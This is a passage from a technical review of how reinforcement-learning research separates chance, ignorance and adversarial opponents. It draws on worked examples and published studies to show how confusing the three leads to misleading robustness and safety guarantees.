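where ρ_α is the α-quantile over the agent's belief about the next-state distribution p. A computer can solve this as easily in form as the ordinary Bellman equation, but the answer isn't the quantile of the whole return, because quantiles don't add up from step to step.

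Song and colleagues prove that the method still gives a valid lower bound if the agent uses a stricter level at each step. With S states, the level must be 1 − (1 − α)^(1/S) for the bound to hold with probability 1 − α. For 16 states and a 10 per cent risk, the level is 0.66 per cent, so the bound can become very conservative in large problems.

The quantile level also controls exploration. Levels below one half tend to penalise actions the agent has rarely tried, and levels above one half tend to reward them. Both effects shrink in proportion to 1/√N as the number of observations N grows. Song and colleagues therefore start with a low level and gradually raise it, especially for rarely tried actions.

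They compared this schedule with fixed levels of 10, 30 and 50 per cent over 100 runs of each test. In a chain of ten states with the main reward at the far end, the agent stayed near the start under all three fixed levels but reached the reward under the rising level. In a grid with a shortcut that led into a trap 70 or 90 per cent of the time, some caution helped. The 30 per cent level generally lost less reward than 50 per cent, but 10 per cent sometimes lost more than 30. None of the fixed levels suited both problems. The comparison included posterior sampling but no worst-case policy, so it doesn't show how the method ranks against a robust MDP.

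### Why the Bellman equation allows so few objectives

Benyamine and colleagues prove that, for most risk measures, it is impossible to apply the measure (a quantile or CVaR, for example) to the belief about the kernel and still get the exact result by solving an ordinary-looking equation. They treat the kernel as random, take the mean return under each kernel, and apply a risk measure ρ to these means. They assume that ρ depends only on the distribution of the means, isn't constant, and never falls when every mean rises or stays the same.

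Only three objectives meet the requirement that a Bellman equation give the right value in every finite MDP where beliefs about different states are independent and the possible kernels form a convex set.

| Objective over kernels | Fixed kernel | Kernel redrawn at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Yes | Yes |
| Best case | Yes | Yes |
| Average | No | Yes |
| Quantile, CVaR or entropic risk | No | No |

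The proof starts from the fact that a Bellman equation multiplies future values by γ and by transition probabilities, so ρ must scale by the same factors. Entropic risk does not scale this way. If the gamble's payments of 12 and −20 were the mean returns under two kernels, entropic risk with θ = 0.1 would score the gamble at 4.22, but doubling both payments would give −10.35 instead of 8.44.

A Bellman equation also adds up contributions from different states, so when the unknowns are independent, the score of a sum must equal the sum of the scores. CVaR does not meet this requirement. At the 5 per cent level the gamble scores −20, but two independent copies together score −9.6 instead of −40, because both are unlikely to go wrong at once.

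These two requirements leave only the worst case, the average, the best case and mixtures of them. Mixtures fail over successive steps because evaluating a task step by step can give a different value from evaluating it as a whole. Suppose two steps succeed with independent unknown probabilities, each uniform between 0 and 1, and the objective is half the worst case plus half the average. Each step scores 0.25, so working step by step gives 0.0625 for succeeding at both. Applying the objective to the whole task gives 0.125.

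Benyamine and colleagues also prove a version in which ρ must change continuously with the distribution. This condition rules out the worst case, which can change abruptly when a terrible kernel has even a tiny probability. It also rules out the best case, leaving only the average with redrawn kernels.

The theorem rules out an exact, general-purpose equation over the original states, but the other objectives may still be reasonable and possible to optimise. One approach is to enlarge the state, as the Bayes-adaptive MDP does by including beliefs. Another is to use nested risk, which applies the risk measure again at each step, as 1R2R and Bayesian-risk MDPs do.

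A third approach uses gradient methods to improve the policy directly, without the equation. These methods can stop at a policy that no small change improves, even though a very different policy would do better. Rigter and colleagues included one in their 2021 tests. At the 3 per cent level, it scored slightly higher than RA-BAMCP in the driving task, 23.9 to 23.5, but it scored only 2.9 in the betting game, where never betting guarantees 10.

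## Whether data can tell the three apart

A designer who wants to adjust an agent's caution about chance and about ignorance separately, as the researchers behind 1R2R suggest, needs a measure of each. The usual one splits the variance of an outcome Y. If θ stands for the unknown facts, such as the true kernel, then

$$\text{Var}(Y)=\mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\text{Var}(Y\mid\theta)\right]+\text{Var}_\theta\left(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid\theta]\right).$$

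The first term is the variance that would remain if the agent knew θ, averaged over its belief about θ, and it measures chance. The second term is how much the mean outcome varies with θ, and it measures ignorance.

If a coin lands heads with probability θ, and heads scores 1 and tails 0, the variance of a toss is θ(1 − θ). When θ is unknown and the agent considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, chance contributes 1/6 to the variance of the next toss and ignorance of θ contributes 1/12, for a total of 1/4. After 49 heads in 98 tosses, the agent's distribution over θ is Beta(50, 50), so chance contributes about 0.2475 and ignorance about 0.0025.

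The total variance is still 1/4, because the agent gives heads a probability of one half both times. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) therefore calls the distinction moot for anyone who cares about only one toss. The distinction matters over many tosses because they all share the same θ. The variance of the number of heads in n tosses is n times the chance part plus n² times the ignorance part.

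| What the agent knows | Chance, one toss | Ignorance, one toss | Standard deviation of heads in the next 100 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the coin | 0.1667 | 0.0833 | 29 |
| 49 heads in 98 tosses | 0.2475 | 0.0025 | 7 |
| The coin is fair | 0.25 | 0 | 5 |

After 98 tosses, ignorance accounts for 1 per cent of the variance of the next toss but half the variance of the total over the next hundred. The same happens in an MDP. For the machine with a fixed but unknown survival probability, chance accounts for most of the variance of any single step, but ignorance accounts for most of the variance of the return. The return's variance is about 5.7, of which 2.2 comes from chance and 3.5 from ignorance.

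### Measuring the split in sequential problems

*Offline Bayesian Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification and Posterior Value Optimisation* (Valdettaro and Faisal, 2024) calculates this split for MDPs small enough to list state by state. It draws many kernels from the agent's posterior and solves two sets of linear equations for each, one for the return's mean and one for its variance. The average of the variances is the chance part, and the variance of the means is the ignorance part.

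Valdettaro and Faisal tried this on a grid with a cliff, where a random push sometimes moves the agent downwards whatever it does. The ignorance estimate became small as the dataset grew, and the chance estimate rose with the probability of a push, as they should. A rival method, which trains several neural networks to predict the whole distribution of returns, did worse. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) explains that this method counts disagreement between the networks as ignorance and the spread of their averaged prediction as chance. On the grid, the networks always disagreed little by the end of training, even when the dataset was tiny. Valdettaro and Faisal attribute this to the method not modelling doubt about the kernel. If an action was recorded only twice and reached the goal both times, every network can learn that it always works.

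Their own method needs a prior, and the choice of prior can greatly affect the results. They applied the method to intensive-care records with 752 patient states and 25 treatments. Under one standard prior, the inferred transitions were essentially random. A prior that allowed only death and the outcomes already in the records gave noticeably different values and a different policy.

Listing every state is impossible in larger problems. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022) added four uncertainty estimators to DQN, the algorithm from the clothing experiment. Dropout switches off random parts of the network and measures how much the predictions change. An ensemble compares the predictions of several networks. Deep kernel learning fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance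 from the data, to features that the network has learned. PostNet estimates how densely the training data cover the region around the current state. The simulated tasks were balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a jointed arm and landing a spacecraft.

| Method | Separate estimate of chance | Ignorance estimate falls during training | Flags states made of pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Yes | No | Poorly |
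| Ensemble | Yes | No | Poorly |
| Deep kernel learning | No | No | Well |
| PostNet | Yes | Yes | Well |

Charpentier and colleagues then disturbed the states, actions or transitions with increasingly strong random noise. Agents that chose actions by sampling from their ignorance estimate received higher rewards than those that sampled from their chance estimate, and maintained high rewards when the transitions were disturbed. Deep kernel learning and PostNet gave higher ignorance estimates under most kinds of disturbance, though every method had difficulty with disturbed actions.

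These results show that the two estimates can be useful for different things, but not that either is accurate, because the correct values were unknown. The noise was random, so the experiment provides no evidence about opponents. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) still finds practical problems with deep networks, both in representing ignorance reliably and in carrying it from one state's value to another's, and proposes remedies.

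### Tests with known answers

*Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) points out that most datasets don't include the true amount of chance. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026), Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the inputs of 13 real datasets and generating the outputs from functions and noise of known kinds. They could then calculate how uncertain a learner ought to be at every input. They tested 17 methods on 312 tasks, with ten repeats of each.

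Each method's score measured how well it ranked the inputs from least to most uncertain, with 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. The scores ran from 0.42 to 0.86 for chance but only from 0.16 to 0.69 for ignorance. Most methods missed errors that came from their own bias. The score ignores scale, so a method could score 1 even if its uncertainty estimates were all ten times too large.

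Earlier work had suggested that the separation often fails altogether. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) describes pairs of estimates that are nearly perfectly correlated, with the chance estimate about as good as the ignorance estimate at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Wizgall and colleagues found more mixed results. The true values of chance and ignorance had an average correlation of 0.42, so good estimates of them should also be somewhat correlated. One method's two estimates had a correlation of 1.00, so they gave essentially the same ranking, but those from an ensemble of neural networks had a correlation of 0.36.

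Wizgall and colleagues also examined the kind of detection test that Charpentier and colleagues used. They trained the methods on white wines and had them flag red ones. Red wines are chemically so different from white ones that they can be identified by their distance from the training data, and the methods ranked much as they did against the known answers. When the researchers matched the red and white wines for distance, the two methods with the best estimates of ignorance did little better than guessing, and an ensemble did best. Success at flagging unfamiliar states is therefore weak evidence that an agent's ignorance estimate is right. All these tasks involved single predictions, so it is unknown how far the rankings carry over to sequences of decisions.

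One remedy is to train the two estimates separately. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) gives each its own part of the model and its own target, which is prediction error for ignorance and lasting ambiguity in the labels for chance. On five benchmarks, this greatly reduced the correlation between the estimates without making predictions worse. The method needs labels that reveal ambiguity, such as several annotators' answers to the same question, and a robot that brakes only once in each exact situation has no comparable data.

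### Chance in one model, ignorance in another

Some researchers think better estimators can't solve the problem, because there is no single correct split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty to estimate. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory (their word for aleatoric) otherwise.

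The split between chance and ignorance depends on which variables the model includes. Suppose a robot tries a million times to stop on its mark and succeeds half the time. Its model treats every attempt alike, so the variance splits into 0.25 for chance and practically 0 for ignorance. But half the attempts were on carpet, where the robot succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and half on tiles, where it succeeds 10 per cent of the time. Once a sensor identifies the surface, the variance on either one is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The other 0.16 came from not knowing the surface. A model that also included dust and tyre temperature might explain part of the 0.09.

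The robot's records may reveal this, depending on the order of the attempts. If the robot makes several attempts in a row on one surface, neighbouring results agree 82 per cent of the time instead of 50, and an analyst could notice. If the surface is picked at random for each attempt, the results look exactly like tosses of a fair coin.

The same trade-off appears in earthquake engineering. According to *The Role of Epistemic Uncertainty Estimations in Seismic Safety Decision Making*, simpler models of ground motion involve more chance and less ignorance than detailed ones, so a crude model can seem to rest on better knowledge than a good one. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* that in machine learning, a model's unacknowledged bias similarly inflates the estimate of chance and shrinks that of ignorance.

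*Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (ICLR Blogposts) also lists conflicting definitions of chance. One is the error that the best model in a given class would still make after unlimited data. Another is the variance of the outcome at each input, which excludes error caused by an overly simple model. For a robot that senses the surface but whose model ignores it, chance is 0.25 under the first definition and 0.09 under the second.

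Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that researchers have used "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for too many quantities. One of their objections applies to the coin. Before any tosses, the split assigns a variance of 1/6 to chance. But the variance that remains after endless tosses will be 1/4 if the coin is fair and 0 if it has two heads. The 1/6 is only the agent's average guess at this remaining variance, and such guesses can be far off when there is little data.

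They also show that how much uncertainty an agent can reduce depends on how it gathers data. If the courier always takes the familiar route, for example, she will never learn about the new one. Bickford Smith and colleagues would have her start from the decision she faces and ask how much her expected loss should fall if she gathers a given amount of new data in a given way.

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen still consider the split useful. It tells an engineer which uncertainties might be worth reducing, and ignoring it can hide dependence between events. Suppose two backup pumps of the same design each have a 10 per cent chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent chance events, both pumps fail 1 per cent of the time. But if the 10 per cent is an average over two equally likely possibilities, a sound design that never fails and a flawed one that fails 20 per cent of the time,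 the probability that both fail is half of 4 per cent, or 2 per cent. An engineer who treats all the uncertainty as chance would therefore estimate half the correct probability, even though a metallurgist with a finer model might separate chance from ignorance differently.

That seems to be the right reply to the sceptics, because the decision depends on the model just as the split does. A designer who can't fit a surface sensor loses nothing by treating the surface as chance, as long as later floors have the same mix of carpet and tiles. In a building with only tiles, the robot's success rate would fall from 50 to 10 per cent, and the designer could not have foreseen the drop from even a million earlier attempts.

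### An opponent who looks like a coin

In the example of the traveller and the two routes, the opponent's equilibrium policy is to block route 1 with probability 0.625 and route 2 otherwise. After 1,000 runs the records might show 625 blocks on route 1, in no particular order. The variance then splits into about 0.2342 for chance and 0.0002 for ignorance, so the traveller appears to know nearly everything there is to know. A coin with the same bias would produce such records just as often, so no statistical analysis of them can distinguish the opponent from the coin.

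Both routes average 3.75 in these records, so a traveller who believes a coin decides the blocking may as well take route 2 every time. An opponent can exploit that by always blocking route 2.

Neither category fits this case well. The 0.625 isn't a fixed property of the road, as it would be if it came from chance, and more records under the old policy won't show what happens under a new one. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) has a separate category, ontological uncertainty, for doubt about whether a model has the right variables and structure. A model of the roads that leaves out the opponent is wrong in this way.

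A Bayesian could object that the opponent's response rule is another unknown fact, which the traveller can hold a belief about and gather evidence on. This is reasonable if the rule stays the same. But to learn the rule, the traveller has to see how the opponent responds to more than one policy.

### Changing the policy

If a kernel doesn't react, the probability that an action in a given state leads to a given next state is the same whatever policy the agent follows. This suggests a test. The agent uses one policy for a while, switches to another, and compares the transition frequencies for each state and action separately. (Overall frequencies will change anyway, because a new policy visits different states.)

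Suppose the traveller switches from the safe mixture to always taking route 1. A coin would still block route 1 on 62.5 per cent of runs, so the probability of seven blocks in a row would be only 3.7 per cent. An opponent who reacts at once and fully is therefore easy to spot. But if the opponent reacts only slightly, raising the blocking rate to 67.5 per cent, the traveller needs about 1,400 runs under each policy for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change at the 5 per cent significance level.

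A change in the frequencies has other possible explanations. The roads may have become worse since the first policy ended. Running the policies in randomly ordered blocks controls for this, but each block has to be long enough for an opponent to notice the switch. A hidden variable, such as the time of day, may also be responsible. If the new policy gets the traveller to the fork at rush hour, route 1 will be blocked more often without anyone choosing to block it. And a reaction needn't be hostile, since another courier may be trying to keep out of the way. The test detects only that the frequencies depend on the policy, so the designer has to find the cause by other means.

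A negative result is harder to interpret, because the opponent may be patient. Suppose the opponent keeps blocking route 2 on 70 per cent of runs, as before, while the traveller tries route 1 for 100 runs. The traveller then averages 7 per run instead of the game's value of 3.75, so the opponent gives up 325 in total. If the traveller then adopts route 1 for good, the opponent can block it every time and recover the loss in 87 runs.

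The traveller can make this unprofitable by continuing to watch. Under the old habit, three blocks in a row on route 1 have a probability of 2.7 per cent, so the traveller would have reason to return to the safe mixture long before the 87 runs were up. Watching helps much less when the opponent needs only one success. If the traveller would lose a vehicle worth 1,000 in a single ambush, the opponent can still gain overall after behaving like a coin through the whole trial.

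The opponent may also be absent during testing. KataGo's self-play included no adversary trained to beat it, and a delivery robot's trial in a private warehouse involves no thieves, so changing the policy in such a trial can't provoke anyone. Even when an opponent is present, rare attacks are easy to miss. If it attacks on 1 per cent of runs, chosen at random, 300 runs have about a 5 per cent chance of including no attack. If it can recognise a test and stay away, 300 runs without an attack put no limit on how often it will attack later.

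## How confusing the three produces misleading robustness claims

Suppose the designer of a delivery robot reports that it fails in 1 per cent of cases. What this means for the next 100 runs depends on where the 1 per cent comes from.

A 1 per cent failure rate can mean different things for a robot that makes 100 runs. If it describes chance, each run carries its own independent risk, and the probability of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. If it describes ignorance, it may be the probability that the designer's model is wrong in a way that always causes failure. There is then a 1 per cent probability that all 100 runs fail, and otherwise they all succeed. The 1 per cent may also be the share of conditions in which the robot fails, such as certain street corners. An opponent who can steer the robot there can make every run fail.

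| Source of the 1 per cent | Mean number of failures | At least one failure | All 100 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 1 | 63% | Practically never |
| A model that may be wrong | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Conditions an opponent can bring about | Up to 100 | Up to 100% | Up to 100% |

The first two rows have the same mean but require different precautions. A firm that sets aside enough money for five failures runs short only 0.05 per cent of the time if the failures are due to chance. If the model may be wrong, the firm runs short 1 per cent of the time, and then it has 95 failures it can't pay for.

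The strength of test evidence also depends on the kind of uncertainty. A robot with a 1 per cent chance of failure on each run completes 100 runs without failing 37 per cent of the time, so a clean record is weak evidence against that failure rate. A fault that causes failure every time would show up on the first run, as long as the test conditions match the real ones.

### A guarantee for a drone of exactly 1 kg

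Doyle's 1978 counterexample showed that a controller can handle noise optimally and still fail because of a small error in the model. Badings and colleagues measured how the same kind of error affects a guarantee. Their simulated drone had to reach a position of at least 8 within 12 steps while keeping its speed below 10. Its mass could be anything from 0.75 to 1.25 kg. They set the random noise near zero so that any difference would come from the mass.

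The baseline method assumed a mass of exactly 1 kg. For each starting state, it computed a controller and a lower bound on the probability of success. Badings and colleagues then simulated flights with other masses and checked whether the drone's success rate was at least as high as the bound. At the limit of the mass range, 6 per cent of the baseline's controllers fell short of their bounds, while all the controllers from the method that allowed for the whole range met theirs.

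The same thrust changes the speed of a 0.75 kg drone by a third more than that of a 1 kg drone. In the simulated flights at 0.75 kg, the baseline's drone left the safe range of speeds. Both methods used 20,000 samples of the noise to estimate their probabilities. More samples would not have helped the baseline, because they would only have shown more precisely how gusts affect a drone of the wrong mass.

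For each sample of noise, the robust method instead draws a box around all the states the drone could reach with any permitted mass. The spread of the boxes comes from the noise, and their size comes from ignorance of the mass. The method then counts how many boxes lie wholly inside a region and how many at least touch it. If 18,000 of the 20,000 boxes lie inside and another 1,000 overlap the edge, the probability of landing in the region is between about 90 and 95 per cent, before any allowance for sampling error.

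The 6 per cent is a share of starting states, so it doesn't mean that 6 per cent of flights failed. It also doesn't show how far each controller fell short, since a controller with a guarantee of 95 per cent that achieved 94 would count as a failure. The robust method's guarantee doesn't cover a 2 kg drone, although its bounds held in the tests for masses somewhat outside the stated range.

A range in such a model can reflect a computational shortcut rather than ignorance. In a second test, Badings and colleagues controlled the temperature of five rooms whose radiators had an uncertain power output. A full model could have predicted the influence of neighbouring rooms, but solving even two rooms together exhausted the computer's memory. They therefore treated that influence as an unknown disturbance, which let them solve each room separately. As a result, the worst case covered some combinations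 of temperatures that the building could never produce.

*Correct-by-Construction Control for Stochastic and Uncertain Dynamical Models via Formal Abstractions* (2023), a short survey of this line of research, describes controllers that provably satisfy their specifications. The proof applies to the dynamical model, including whatever noise and parameter ranges the engineer put into it. A customer who hears only that a controller is "correct by construction" could easily think the proof applies to the physical drone.

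### Random noise described as a worst case

A policy can have a high average success rate under domain randomisation and still do badly in some of the simulators. Suppose one simulator in 20 has a very slippery floor, and a policy succeeds on 20 per cent of runs there and 99 per cent in the rest. Its average is 95 per cent, but if the real floor is that slippery, the robot fails on four runs out of five.

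*Robustness to Multi-Modal Environment Uncertainty in MARL Using Curriculum Learning* (Agrawal, Aralikatti and colleagues, 2023) illustrates how a claim can shift from one kind of uncertainty to another. The researchers train several agents in a shared environment. They are motivated by ignorance, because a simulator may differ from the real world. Their equation takes the worst case, a minimum over sets of possible rewards, transitions, observations and actions. But they call all four kinds of uncertainty aleatoric, and their experiments add random noise from a bell curve, cut off at two standard deviations. The environment's own transitions are deterministic.

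The difference between random and worst-case noise grows with the number of steps. Suppose noise of this kind pushes a robot sideways, with a standard deviation of 1 cm before it is cut off at 2 cm. Over 25 steps, independent pushes partly cancel, and their total has a standard deviation of about 4.4 cm. If every push were instead the worst permitted, the robot would move 50 cm. A policy can cope well with the random pushes and fail completely under the worst-case ones, even though no push exceeds 2 cm in either case.

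*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compares random and chosen disturbances to the observations of a simulated four-legged robot trained with PPO. In one test, the disturbance was drawn uniformly at random between 0.2 and 0.8. In the other, a large language model received the task, the current state and the reward, and chose a disturbance within the same limits. The language model's choices reduced the robot's performance more, but they may still have been far from the worst possible, because nobody proved that it found the most damaging disturbance.

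*Robust Gymnasium* sometimes blurs this distinction. Its text describes the disturbances in one set of experiments as random draws from a bell curve, but the caption under the results calls them an "adversary attack". A reader who saw only the caption would think that PPO had faced an opponent trying to make it fail.

### Small sets and single adversaries

A real worst-case calculation can also mislead when its uncertainty set is small. In the earlier backup, letting nature move a tenth of the probability gave a guarantee of 6.8, but an opponent who can choose the next state will always pick the one worth 0. Even a set that includes all of an opponent's options can mislead if it assumes a fixed kernel, as with the hidden switch. KataGo's developers likewise defended it against the attacks they knew, but a retrained attacker still won many games.

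Training against an adversary does not remove this difficulty, because the adversary specialises too. Gu and colleagues tested ATLA, which trains an agent alongside a learned adversary, on two robot-arm tasks. The arm had to open a door whose distance and handle height varied together, and lift an object whose position and colour varied together. ATLA did worse than RSC, a method that trains on altered versions of its experience.

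This is only a partial test of ATLA, since RSC was designed for misleading correlations of this kind and two of the benchmark's creators had helped develop RSC. But it shows that an agent can train against an adversary and still be weak against changes the adversary never made. In fairness to ATLA, nobody should expect an adversary that disturbs observations to prepare a robot for a different door. The error is calling the trained agent robust without adding "to disturbed observations".

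### Lucky outcomes read as skill

Chance can also mislead an agent through its training data. A Decision Transformer learns from recorded runs to predict the next action, given the current state and the return that followed. A designer then asks for a high return, and the agent takes the action that usually preceded such a return in the records. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) explains why this fails when outcomes are random.

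Their simplest test has three actions. One always pays 1. Another is a gamble that pays 1 half the time and loses 6 otherwise, for an average of −2.5. The third is a worse gamble that never pays exactly 1. The records contain each action equally often. By Bayes' rule, the probability of action a among runs that earned R is

$$p(a\mid R)=\frac{\pi_D(a)\,p(R\mid a)}{\sum_{a'}\pi_D(a')\,p(R\mid a')},$$

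where π_D(a) is how often the records contain action a. Among runs that earned 1, the gamble therefore appears one time in three:

$$\frac{\tfrac13\times\tfrac12}{\tfrac13\times\tfrac12+\tfrac13\times 1}=\frac13.$$

An agent conditioned on a return of 1 copies these proportions. Its average return is −2.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 ≈ −0.17, although the sure payment would give it 1 every time. More data would only make its estimate of the proportions more accurate. If the records came from someone who took the gamble, which averages −2.5, 90 per cent of the time and the sure payment 5 per cent, the agent would average −2.15.

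Selecting runs by their return changes the apparent transition kernel. In the runs with a return of 1, the gamble never loses. Paster and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way can reliably reach a goal only if selecting the runs that reached it leaves the transition probabilities unchanged.

Their remedy, ESPER, sorts runs into groups so that knowing a run's group doesn't help predict random transitions. It then replaces each run's return with its group's average. In the gambling test, an ideal grouping puts together all runs that took the same action, so a lucky win on the gamble gets the label −2.5. An agent given a target return of 1 then takes the sure payment.

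Paster and colleagues also tested these methods on Connect Four and the puzzle game 2048. The best possible score on each is 1. The Connect Four opponent sometimes failed to play in the rightmost column, so a player who always stacked pieces there could win by luck.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
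| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

CQL is an older method that estimates the average value of each action, so it handled the gamble correctly. The Decision Transformer's score for Connect Four is at most 0.2 in the paper's text but 0.80 in its table, so that comparison is unreliable. In the game 2048, increasing the data from 5 to 100 per cent of the 5 million recorded steps did not improve the Decision Transformer.

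A weak opponent can make a policy look better than it is, just as good luck can. Tang, Marques and colleagues (2024) point out in *Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer* that a high recorded return may only show that the opponent played badly. Their method, ARDT, therefore trains the agent on worst-case returns against the opponent's recorded actions.

That correction brought back the original problem with chance. Tang, Cheng and Kumar (2025), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling*, give a game in which the agent can take a sure 8 or a tempting action. After the tempting action, the opponent's best reply leads to a state worth 5 with probability 0.9 and a state worth 15 with probability 0.1. The action is therefore worth

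$$0.9\times 5+0.1\times 15=6$$

in the worst case. ARDT ignores these probabilities, so the rare 15 can make the action look better than the sure 8.

Tang, Cheng and Kumar's method, CART, averages over chance and takes the minimum over the opponent's actions. On five small artificial games, it had the highest average return against an optimal opponent. Its training data included every possible run, so the experiments tested how it handles chance combined with an opponent, but not how it handles opponent moves missing from the data.

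### One label, many disturbances

"Robust" is often too broad a word even when a study has tested exactly what its authors say. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, divide each step of an agent's interaction with its environment into five parts. If s is the state, o the observation, a the action, s′ the next state and r the reward, then

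$$p(s,o,a,s',r)=p(s)\,p(o\mid s)\,p(a\mid s,o)\,p(s'\mid s,a)\,p(r\mid s,a,s').$$

A change in any factor can cause trouble. For a delivery robot, the first factor might change because the robot starts from a different depot, the second because its camera is dirty, and the third because engineers compress its neural network to fit a cheaper chip. A wet floor changes the fourth factor, the transition kernel, and a new scoring rule changes the fifth.

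The change may also happen between training and use, during operation, or both. That makes 15 combinations even if only one factor changes. A robot that copes with a floor that was wet from the start has handled one of them. This doesn't show that it can adapt if the floor becomes wet halfway through a delivery, or that it can cope with a dirty camera.

Wibowo and colleagues mapped a selection of studies onto this scheme and found that each covered only some of the five parts. None tested a change in the observations or in how the hardware carries out the policy. The ranking of methods depended on which part changed, both in published benchmarks and in the team's own grid experiments with three standard algorithms, and no method was best in every case.

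Gu and colleagues' Robust-Gymnasium benchmark makes such comparisons easier. It has more than 60 tasks and can disturb the observations, rewards, actions or environment, at every step or only occasionally. In a simulated running task, PPO's performance fell quickly as the noise in its observations or actions increased, especially if it had trained without noise. OMPO, a method designed for changing dynamics, did much worse when gravity and wind varied than when they stayed constant. Of two methods with safety limits, one got worse quickly with noisy actions or cost signals, while the other did better with noise than without it.

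The taxonomy classifies changes by what changed and when, but not by whether the change responds to the policy, which robustness claims also depend on. A road that becomes slippery and a rival who starts blocking the road both change the transition kernel during operation, so they fall into the same category.

### What a guarantee needs from its world model

Some researchers want guarantees for AI systems far more capable than drone controllers. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

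A safety proof depends on how the world model represents uncertainty. Suppose a verifier proves that, in its world model, the probability of serious harm is at most one in a million per run, but there is a 1 per cent probability that the model omits something that makes harm certain. Over 1,000 runs, chance contributes at most 0.1 per cent to the probability of any harm, while the possible omission contributes 1 per cent. A more precise proof about the same model would reduce only the 0.1 per cent contribution from chance.

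Safeguarded AI, a British research programme that Dalrymple designed, therefore calls for world models that can express both probabilities and ranges without probabilities. Badings and colleagues' small drone model does this by combining sampled noise with an interval for the drone's mass. A model of a company or a power grid would also have to include people who respond to the AI system. Their responses can't go into the noise term, for the same reason the traveller shouldn't treat the opponent on the two routes as a coin toss.

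Yoshua Bengio and colleagues took a related approach in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). Their system assigns probabilities to possible theories of the world and finds the highest probability of harm under any theory that remains plausible. They prove that, with high probability, this is an upper bound on the true probability of harm, provided the prior includes the true theory.

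The result can depend on which theories the designer counts as plausible. Suppose three theories have probabilities of 90, 9 and 1 per cent, and an action's risk of causing harm under them is 0.1, 2 and 60 per cent respectively. The average risk is 0.87 per cent, which would meet a limit of 1 per cent. The highest risk is 2 per cent if the designer ignores the least likely theory and 60 per cent otherwise.

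Critics of these proposals, such as Andrew Dickson in a 2024 essay on formal verification, argue that nobody can model the physical world accurately and completely enough for strong proofs about it. That objection is much weaker for a drone with one unknown mass than for an AI system that acts across a whole economy. Either way, users can judge a guarantee only if they know which models it covers.

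### A form for a sound claim

Most of the errors above come from leaving out part of the claim. A complete version of a robustness claim about a success rate can take this form:

$$\Pr_{\text{data}}\left[\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P}\ \Pr_{\text{run}}\left(\text{success}\mid\pi,P\right)\ \ge\ \lambda\ \right]\ \ge\ 1-\delta.$$

The inner probability is over runs with one kernel P, so it covers chance. The minimum covers ignorance about which kernel in the set 𝒫 is true. The outer probability is over the data the designer used to build the set and choose the policy π. If an opponent or a changing environment can alter the kernel during a run, the minimum has to range over rules for choosing the kernel, and the claim must state what information each choice can depend on. A Bayesian would replace the outer probability with a probability distribution representing a belief about the models, and would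 have to state the prior.

In the 1 per cent example, the chance of failure on each run belongs in 1 − λ, and the doubt about the model belongs in δ. If both are present, with λ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the mean number of failures in 100 runs could be as high as 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99, almost twice the one failure a reader would expect from "99 per cent reliable".

Badings and colleagues' main theorem already has this form. If we ask the same questions of Agrawal and colleagues' statement that their approach achieves "state-of-the-art levels of robustness", we can see what it leaves out.

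| What the claim must specify | Badings and colleagues' drone | Agrawal and colleagues' agents |
|---|---|---|
| Which kernels | Every mass from 0.75 to 1.25 kg | One deterministic environment, with random noise added to actions in some tests |
| Fixed, redrawn or reactive | Fixed mass, with noise redrawn at each step | Noise redrawn at each step, without regard to the policy |
| Who observes what | The controller sees position and speed | The agents see a noisy state in some tests, and nobody chooses the noise |
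| Probability over runs | At least the computed bound for each starting state | An average over 1,000 evaluation runs |
| Probability over models | A chosen confidence level over the noise samples | None |

Agrawal and colleagues could then claim that, in three simulated tasks, agents trained on gradually increasing noise did better on average than agents trained by the same method without that schedule. The noise came from a truncated bell curve of a stated size, affected the agents' observations or actions, and did not depend on their policies. The averages are from 1,000 evaluation runs of each trained model in an environment whose own transitions were deterministic. The claim would not cover noise that someone chooses in order to do harm, and it would give no confidence level for a real environment that differs from the simulator.
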